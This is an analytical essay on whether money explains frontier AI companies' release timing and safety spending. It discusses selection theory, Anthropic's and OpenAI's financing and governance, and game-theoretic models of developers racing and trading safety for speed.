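# How far money explains what AI companies do

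## What it means to explain a company's conduct by money

Journalists, critics and former employees often use money to explain when companies that build advanced AI release a model, how long they test it first and how many people they employ to make it safe. Such explanations are especially common for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A money-centred explanation attributes a decision to what the company, its investors or its staff gain or lose financially from it. Rival explanations attribute decisions to leaders' beliefs about AI, their wish for power or the way organisations work.

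OpenAI's choice of a launch date for its GPT-4o model shows how much the phrase "for the money" can cover. According to unnamed current and former employees cited in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), OpenAI set the launch event for 13 May 2024 to draw attention away from Google, which planned to show new AI features at its developer conference the next day. That left the safety teams nine days to assess the model. They asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at such requests, but this time she told them that the date could not move. OpenAI disputes the account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

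If the account is right, perhaps someone at OpenAI wanted the money. That is an explanation by motive, in which a person wants something and chooses accordingly. Kahn and colleagues report a similar case from later the same year. According to one source, Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for a quick release of the next major model, o1, largely to show prospective investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready.

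Or perhaps OpenAI had little choice. A constraint removes options regardless of what anyone wants. In 2024 the company was reportedly losing billions of dollars while trying to raise as much as $7 billion, and even a chief executive with no interest in wealth would have needed investors to believe in it. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn defended explanations of this type in a 1994 article on rational choice. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarises their view as saying that the environment explains behaviour in such cases. We attribute interests to whoever occupies a tightly constrained position, without needing to know their individual psychology.

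Money can also explain conduct through selection, in which companies that do not pursue money fail or fall behind, so the survivors look as if they pursue it. This can happen even if nobody had money in mind or was forced to act as they did. For example, if some AI companies let rivals launch first, tested for as long as their safety staff asked, lost customers and funding, and dropped out, the remaining developers would be the ones that hurry.

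All of these explanations involve an incentive, something in the situation that makes one action more profitable than another. An incentive exists whether or not anyone responds to it, so pointing one out does not yet explain a decision. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Replacing a greedy executive helps if greed drove the decision, but does next to nothing if any successor would face the same investors. Secure funding would lift that constraint. If the explanation is selection, even secure funding might only delay the problem, since a cautious company could keep its principles and still lose its place to a faster one.

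### Acting as if profit were the aim

The idea that markets can produce profit-seeking behaviour without profit-seeking people comes from mid-century economics. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this gives managers no guidance under uncertainty, because every available action has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. If one action has a higher average profit but also a wider spread, it makes no sense to ask which of the two "maximises profit". Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever anyone intended. They don't need to make the largest possible profit, only to do better than their actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly.

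Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this while knowing nothing about the drivers. The successful drivers were lucky, though onlookers might call them far-sighted. Alchian concluded that motivation and foresight are sufficient for such a result but not necessary. He thought that real businesses, rather than acting at random, imitate what has worked for others and proceed by trial and error. Profitable habits can therefore spread among managers who could not explain why those habits are profitable.

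Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a business will prosper if it happens to behave as a profit-maximiser would, and lose resources if it does not, whether it is driven by calculation, habit or chance. Economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit, much as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the equations. Friedman thought the assumption should be tested by whether its predictions come true, and that asking businessmen for their reasons was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

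If AI companies behave as if they wanted profit, a critic can't infer from this what their leaders want, because the as-if argument was designed to do without motives. The as-if assumption also holds only for some questions. Friedman gives the example of cigarette makers. An economist who treats them as perfect competitors should get broadly the right answer about how a tax affects prices, but would have gone wrong about price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal maximum held prices down, so perfect competitors would have cut output. The cigarette makers increased it substantially, apparently because each firm cared more about keeping its market share and the prestige of its brand.

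Selection explains how AI companies behave only under certain conditions, and it is doubtful that the industry meets them. One condition is that there were enough companies that behaved differently. Long survival alone proves little, as Alchian shows with a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. Learning from survivors therefore requires knowing how many started, and five main developers are a very small sample.

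Friedman's argument also requires that losing money be fatal, and it made an exception for firms that outsiders keep supplying with resources. That exception matters little in many industries, but it describes OpenAI in 2024 rather well. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) examines how outside money changes the result. In its model without capital markets, where a firm can spend only what it has earned and kept, profit-maximisers drive out equally patient rivals whose returns are consistently lower. Once investors enter, this can fail, because selection then acts on investors' rules for choosing companies, and firms rise and fall with the investors who favour them. In some of the examples, investors with mistaken expectations grow richer and keep non-maximising firms alive by continuing to fund them. The survival of a developer that depends on outside capital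 therefore turns on its ability to attract that capital, which may or may not go with profit.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a stranger result. In their model a firm's capital at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *y* + *X*(*t*) − *W*(*t*),

where *y* is the starting capital, *X* the accumulated earnings (which are partly random) and *W* the accumulated withdrawals. The firm goes bankrupt when *Y* reaches zero. An owner who wants the largest expected sum of discounted payouts lets capital build up only to a certain level and withdraws everything above it, since extra capital brings diminishing returns. The cushion never grows past that level, and sooner or later a run of losses wipes it out. A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average has a chance of lasting for ever. If new firms are diverse enough, practically all the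 survivors after a long time are firms that did not maximise profit. So even where selection is strong, it may favour something other than strict profit-seeking, such as hoarding capital and growing.

Market conditions must also stay stable long enough for selection to work. Blume and Easley cite a warning by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the most profitable way of behaving can change as the market changes. Frontier AI has been a large commercial market for only a few years, and investors expect the leading company to keep changing. Selection may well be operating in this market, but evidence that the surviving companies hurry does not establish that slower ones failed because they were slow. Tjalling Koopmans, whom Blume and Easley also quote, sensibly concluded that someone who believes in profit-seeking because of selection should postulate the selection itself, not its supposed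 result.

### Whose money, and which sum

AI developers get their money from different sources. OpenAI, which began as a small nonprofit laboratory, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, depend on investors and on selling access to their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* put Anthropic's value in July 2026 at $1.09 trillion and OpenAI's at about $868 billion, based on private-market data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can fund Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, from advertising and other businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for its models largely from advertising. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now called SpaceXAI, raised money from private investors before it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

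In any of these companies, several parties have money at stake, and their interests can differ. The company needs cash for computing power and salaries. Investors gain if they can sell their shares for more than they paid. Executives may care about their own shares, or about keeping a job that depends on the investors' goodwill. Staff often also hold shares, but in the dispute over o1 many of them opposed the launch, which was meant to impress the people who set the share price. Saying that "OpenAI wanted the money" leaves out that disagreement.

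Saying that a company acted for money leaves open whether it was pursuing revenue, profit or a higher valuation. Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. A valuation is what the whole company is worth at the price of its shares, and it can rise even while the company is losing money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic unveils new flagship AI model that’s better at coding* describes a release in May 2026, barely a month after the previous one, as Anthropic neared the close of a funding round that valued it at more than $900 billion.

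A decision that raises one of these quantities can lower another. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was weighing another release before its planned stock-market listing, to counter OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's sales were then running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI, and a new model would help to defend that revenue. It would also cost money, and Anthropic was discussing internally how to balance such spending against profitability. Investors disagreed about whether Astra would affect Anthropic's valuation. Some were reconsidering Anthropic's lead among business customers, while others thought that large companies change suppliers too slowly to endanger it. If revenue explains Anthropic's conduct, we would expect a release, but if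 near-term profit does, we might expect restraint.

### Losses and long horizons

A company that loses money every year can still be following financial incentives closely. Investors pay for expected future profits, which they discount because money later is worth less to them than money now. In the usual notation the value of a company is

*V* = Σ E(*π*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

the sum over future years *t* of expected profit *π*, shrunk by a yearly discount rate *r*. The early terms can be negative. Take an invented company that will lose $5 billion a year for three years and then earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 per cent it is worth about $63 billion today, losses included. At 20 per cent it is worth about $18 billion. This is why rising interest rates had made investors in AI companies more interested in when the profits would arrive, as The Straits Times reported,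 and why the same spending plan can look prudent one year and reckless the next.

The same reasoning creates a problem for anyone who explains conduct by money, because almost any act can count as profitable over a long enough period. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Ten days later Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. A cynic can say that the essay protected a reputation for safety that helps sales, and that the release protected market share. If Anthropic had held the model back, the cynic could have said that it was avoiding a scandal before the listing. Any of these explanations might be true, but together they would fit whatever Anthropic did, so they can't be used to predict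 its conduct.

Companies do spend on recruitment, research and reputation years before they see a return, and safety investment (the money, staff, computing power or time that goes into making a model less likely to cause harm) can be the same kind of spending. But discounting limits how much behavior can be explained this way. A dollar due in thirty years is worth less than six cents today at a rate of 10 per cent, and less than half a cent at 20. Investors who demand high returns will not pay much for benefits that remote, so an explanation that relies on them needs some reason why these investors, or whoever else controls the company, would be so patient. Anyone who offers such an explanation should also specify the time horizon before the outcome is known.

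### What a good explanation has to supply

Anyone who explains a decision by money must specify the payoff, including how much it is, who gets it and by when. They must also identify a person or process that responds to the payoff, because an incentive has no effect if nobody notices it and no market enforces it. Finally, they must predict what would have happened if the payoff had been different.

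If money explains the timing of GPT-4o's launch, the executives who set the date were responding to the prospect of attention in the week of Google's conference, and of the customers and investment that might follow. This explanation predicts that if Google had held its conference in June, OpenAI would have launched later or given its safety teams more than nine days. Murati's earlier launch delays give this some support, but only if no rival event was putting pressure on those launches.

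A release in December 2025 shows what checking such a prediction involves. After Google launched its Gemini 3 Pro model in November, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned its next model, GPT-5.2, for later in December and was bringing it forward in direct response to Google. OpenAI released it on 11 December. Kahn's (2025) *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was the reason for the timing. She said the model had been in development for many months, and other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

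The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Google's launch cannot have been the reason for building a model that already existed, but it could easily have moved the release by a week or two. The testing dates don't show whether it did. A release schedule dated before Gemini 3 would be much better evidence than anything an executive says afterwards.

Even proof that OpenAI moved the launch date would not show why. An executive would have brought the launch forward whether they wanted investors' money, believed that the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead, or could not bear to lose to Google. This is called observational equivalence: the explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot show which one is correct. More examples of hurried launches do not help, since each fits all the explanations equally well. The useful cases are those where the explanations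 predict different behaviour, such as when a company can serve its stated mission only by giving up revenue, or when a rival threatens its prestige but not its sales.

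## The need for capital and who controls the company

A frontier developer has to spend heavily before it has much to sell. Training a new model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A young laboratory without a wealthy parent company can't pay that out of sales, so it turns to outsiders. Shareholders expect their stake to grow, lenders want interest, and data centre owners want contracts that last for years. The developer can meet these obligations only with revenue or with more capital, which investors provide because they expect revenue later.

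Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, that organisations survive by getting resources from others, and that whoever supplies those resources gains influence over what the organisation does. The influence is greater the more the organisation needs the resource, the more freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and the fewer other suppliers there are. Managers can try to reduce it by finding more suppliers, allying with the ones they have, or lobbying. A supplier can have this influence without owning shares or sitting on the board, so a company that rents chips to an AI developer may have more influence over it than its own shareholders do.

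The need for capital does not make profit-seeking inevitable for a developer whose founders care mainly about safety. The argument that it does has plausible steps. The founders believe they can influence how advanced AI turns out only by building it themselves. Building it costs billions, donors rarely give that much, and investors who can provide it want a return. But staying at the frontier is a choice, so the need for capital begins with an aim that money may not explain. Investors may also accept shares that give them no control. And the developer has to cover its bills but does not have to maximize profit, as Alchian pointed out about survival in general.

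### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wrote that research "free from financial obligations" could better focus on benefiting people. They announced $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

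By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that their goal would take far more computing power than donations could buy. They discussed creating a for-profit company with Musk, but raising the money also meant deciding who would control the company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership and the post of chief executive. The talks failed, and he left the board in early 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, and at that multiple it would have had to collect $100 billion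 before reaching the cap. The founders had in mind the possibility that OpenAI would become one of the most profitable companies in history, and the cap would matter only if it did.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it had to change its corporate structure again. It wrote that investors were willing to back it but that at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A company's stated reasons are weak evidence, but the financing terms support OpenAI's account because they tied funding to the restructuring. Investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led the next round, could cut the planned $40 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

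Investors did not get one change that OpenAI had first proposed, an end to the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. On 28 October 2025 it removed the profit cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and Delaware obtained a condition that the directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The need for capital explains well why OpenAI removed the cap, but not why the nonprofit stayed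 in control, which owes more to the two attorneys general and their power to object.

OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), OpenAI postponed the listing, and Altman gave safety concerns as the reason.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. On 26 October 2026 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Revenue had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $4.58 billion in 2025. The first amendment to the filing added results up to the end of September, which Rijo (2026) set out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

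| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

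The net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it is a poor measure of financial pressure because $72.4 billion of it came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed on the notes, and the rule counts that increase as a loss. Business Today wrongly attributed the net loss largely to the cost of computing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* puts the whole computing and infrastructure bill for those six months at $8.9 billion.

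Anthropic has used very little of the money it has raised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, pointed out that by the end of June the company had raised a total of $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The balance was $131.8 billion at the end of September.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the share sale had closed at $83 a share. Investors paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Together with September's balance, the money Anthropic raised comes to about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever the company has spent since.

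Journalists have published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power. In October the company left the overall figure blank, so reporters added up the contracts they could find.

- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion, which covers only future leases of computing and infrastructure.
- UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, summarising a report in Fortune, added between $125 billion and $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031.
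- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with leased chips.
- MarketWatch, as IBTimes UK explains, reached $807 billion by including spending that was possible but not yet firm.

The November amendments supersede all of these. Anthropic first put the total at $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after September, then raised it slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the later breakdown: $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (including the first $70.7 billion), and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

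*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Other contracts are easier to leave. In July, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) described an agreement with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side could cancel on ninety days' notice. If the $900.9 billion includes contracts like that one, a shrinking Anthropic would owe much less.

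### Who can outvote whom

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries no claim on profits but has 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, however many other shares exist. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

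However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: its chair, Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

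NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to work through the directors it appoints. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust restrains the founders only when a large share of employees won't side with them.

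The legal form of a public benefit corporation allows a board to put safety first but does little to require it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who give up profit for safety therefore have a good defence if shareholders sue. But if directors put profit first, Delaware law gives the people affected no right to sue. Only shareholders with enough stock can enforce the duty (in a listed company, 2 per cent of the shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less).

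Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic also warned buyers that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Buyers do not seem to have minded much. Anthropic proposed a price between $70 and $78 and sold at $83, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Perhaps investors expected safety to cost little, or the company to grow so fast that the cost would not matter. Either way, they were betting that they would make money even though they could not remove the founders.

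### What pressure is left

The need for capital hardly constrains Anthropic in the short run, because investors cannot outvote the founders and the company has some $249 billion. If Anthropic sold nothing for a year, it could pay the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months and still have almost $180 billion, less salaries and other running costs. Nothing in these accounts forces it to release a particular model in a particular month.

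Anthropic's finances look tighter over several years. After the first year, its commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, while revenue at the third-quarter rate comes to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, sales and cash on hand would provide about $537 billion by the end of 2030. The committed computing would take $452 billion of that, leaving about $85 billion for everything else. Partner fees and marketing would take about $55 billion more, based on the cost shares in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic might just reach 2031, with almost no cash left and about $449 billion of commitments still to pay.

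This crude calculation assumes that Anthropic neither renegotiates nor raises more money. But it agrees with Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, which concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It is therefore under pressure to keep growing for years. Anthropic can afford to lose a few months of sales to a cautious decision, but it might not be able to afford a policy of caution that left it permanently behind its rivals.

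Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if its revenue grows too slowly. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes normally carry interest of 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15 per cent discount to the market price, without a shareholder vote.

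Amazon's position illustrates Pfeffer and Salancik's point that a supplier can have influence without formal control. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It also receives up to $15 billion of Amazon's financing in instalments, as it reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also sell competing AI services.

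The suppliers depend on Anthropic too. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion under a guarantee if Anthropic stopped paying for leased equipment. They therefore have good reason to keep Anthropic in business, which gives it some bargaining power. As resource dependence theory would predict, Anthropic also runs its models on four families of chips, is arranging to lease capacity in data centres less tied to its competitors, and has told investors that the share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding.

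Anthropic's own leaders signed the commitments, so it is hard to treat them as an outside force. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went into training, research and internal use. Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. A company content to sell its existing models could presumably make a good profit that way for a while, though it would lose customers as rivals improved. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, so the company planned around a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. Money may explain much of what Anthropic does to meet these contracts. Its reasons for signing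 them are another case of observational equivalence, since a wish for profit, influence or first place would have led to similar contracts.

### Whether owners change conduct

Research in other industries suggests that a change of owner can alter conduct a great deal, at least when the new owner is in control. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta, 2024) examines American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies partly with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. The study therefore used how far patients lived from different nursing homes. People tend to choose a nearby home, so whether a patient lives closer to a private-equity home or another one affects where they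 go but should have little to do with how ill they are.

Among short-stay patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, going to a home owned by a private-equity firm raised the chance of dying within 90 days by about 11 per cent. These homes cut nursing staff and complied less well with care standards, which helps to explain the increase.

Nursing homes resemble AI developers in that customers and regulators find it hard to observe quality, so an owner can save money on care without losing much business. But the differences are large. A private equity firm controls the homes it buys and often loads them with debt, whereas Anthropic's outside shareholders have neither a majority of votes nor the power to choose most directors, and OpenAI's shareholders do not appoint its board. The patients are also the homes' customers, while many of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt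 would never have used it. The study is good evidence that owners with control and a strong incentive can make a service more dangerous, but it doesn't show that investors' money has the same effect when the investors lack control.

Research on stock-market listings is closer to Anthropic's situation. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that completed a share sale with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the market falls, so he used swings in the Nasdaq just after filing to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent, and many skilled inventors left. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore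 harder to remove. That somewhat supports the idea behind the founders' share, although patent citations measure something very different from safety investment.

Ownership by a foundation also seems to affect how a company behaves. Several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, have a charitable foundation as their controlling owner. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. These companies are the nearest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation, and a looser one for Anthropic's Trust, which owns no economic stake. But a patient owner does not necessarily care about outsiders, and might only be willing to wait longer for a larger profit. Formal control can also fail when it is most needed. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman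 in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

### A laboratory with a parent

Google DeepMind has no outside investors of its own to satisfy, no share sale to prepare for and no need to impress lenders. Google bought DeepMind, then a young London company, in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of its debts. DeepMind reported its first profit the next year, because other Alphabet companies paid it £826 million for research.

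DeepMind has only one source of money, its parent company Alphabet, so in Pfeffer and Salancik's terms it is about as dependent as an organisation can be. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, partly because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and gave the combined group the job of building its commercial models. DeepMind's researchers have nothing like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to appeal to if Alphabet's management wants something they consider unwise.

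If the need for outside capital were the main reason that developers hurry, Google should have been slower than OpenAI, and until late 2022 it was. It had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely. Then, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, although its access to capital had not changed.

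## How competition trades safety for speed

Google could raise money as easily before ChatGPT as after it, so the need for capital can hardly explain why it suddenly hurried. The difference was that it now had a serious rival. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has models in which a rival alone is enough to make companies hurry. The companies would prefer to go slowly, but they speed up because they expect the others to.

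Later work often starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by skimping on precautions. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, the risk also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

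*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies the idea to competing firms. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The firms believe that coming first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whichever firm caused it.

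In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once somebody reaches AGI. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level. Beyond that, AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

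Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the race safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but above that number it makes the race more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few developers.

In the model, a firm can also sometimes gain by going slower. If it can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. A firm may want industry-wide rules because they would relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Calls for such rules may be both sincere and self-interested, and Bueno de Mesquita says they "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint".

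### A worked example

An invented model, much simpler than the working paper's, gives similar results. Take *n* identical firms. Firm *i* puts a share *x*ᵢ of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning, *p*ᵢ, is its share of all the effort that goes into speed, so *p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / Σ*x*ⱼ. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability *x*ᵢ. Winning safely is worth *V*, and a disaster costs every firm *D*. Firm *i* can then expect

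*p*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)*V* − *D* Σ*p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

The first term is the prize times the chance of winning it safely. The second is the loss from a disaster times the chance that any firm, including firm *i*, causes one.

To find where the race settles, suppose that all the firms have chosen the same *x* and ask whether one of them would gain by going slightly faster. For each unit of extra speed, its expected prize changes by *V*[(*n* − 1) − (2*n* − 1)*x*] / (*n*²*x*), and its expected loss from disaster rises by *D*/*n*. In equilibrium, when no firm can do better by changing only its own choice, these are equal. Solving for *x* gives

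*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / (*V*(2*n* − 1) + *Dn*).

Now suppose each firm would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning safely, so that *D* = *V*. Because all the firms choose the same *x*, *x* is also the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Firms | Share of effort put into speed | What each firm expects | What a firm expects if it quits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | +0.20*V* | about 0 |
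| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20*V* |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09*V* | −0.25*V* |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14*V* | −0.27*V* |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24*V* | −0.31*V* |

The critical number of firms here is three. With five firms, each would be better off if none had started, but none leaves, because a firm that quits gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the disaster the other four may cause.

A worse disaster slows the race but doesn't end it. If *D* is ten times *V*, five firms put only about 7 per cent of their effort into speed, but each still does better by staying than by leaving. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because in its model the loss enters every player's calculation equally and cancels out. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a company thinks its own haste adds to the danger. If it expects the same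 risk whoever wins, it has no selfish reason to slow down.

Commitments work well in the two-firm race. Suppose one firm binds itself to put only 10 per cent into speed. Its rival's best reply is to cut its own share from 20 to about 15 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The cautious firm now expects 0.22*V*, slightly more than before, though the rival does much better at 0.38*V*. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival slows down, the first firm would gain most by raising its share again to about 18 per cent.

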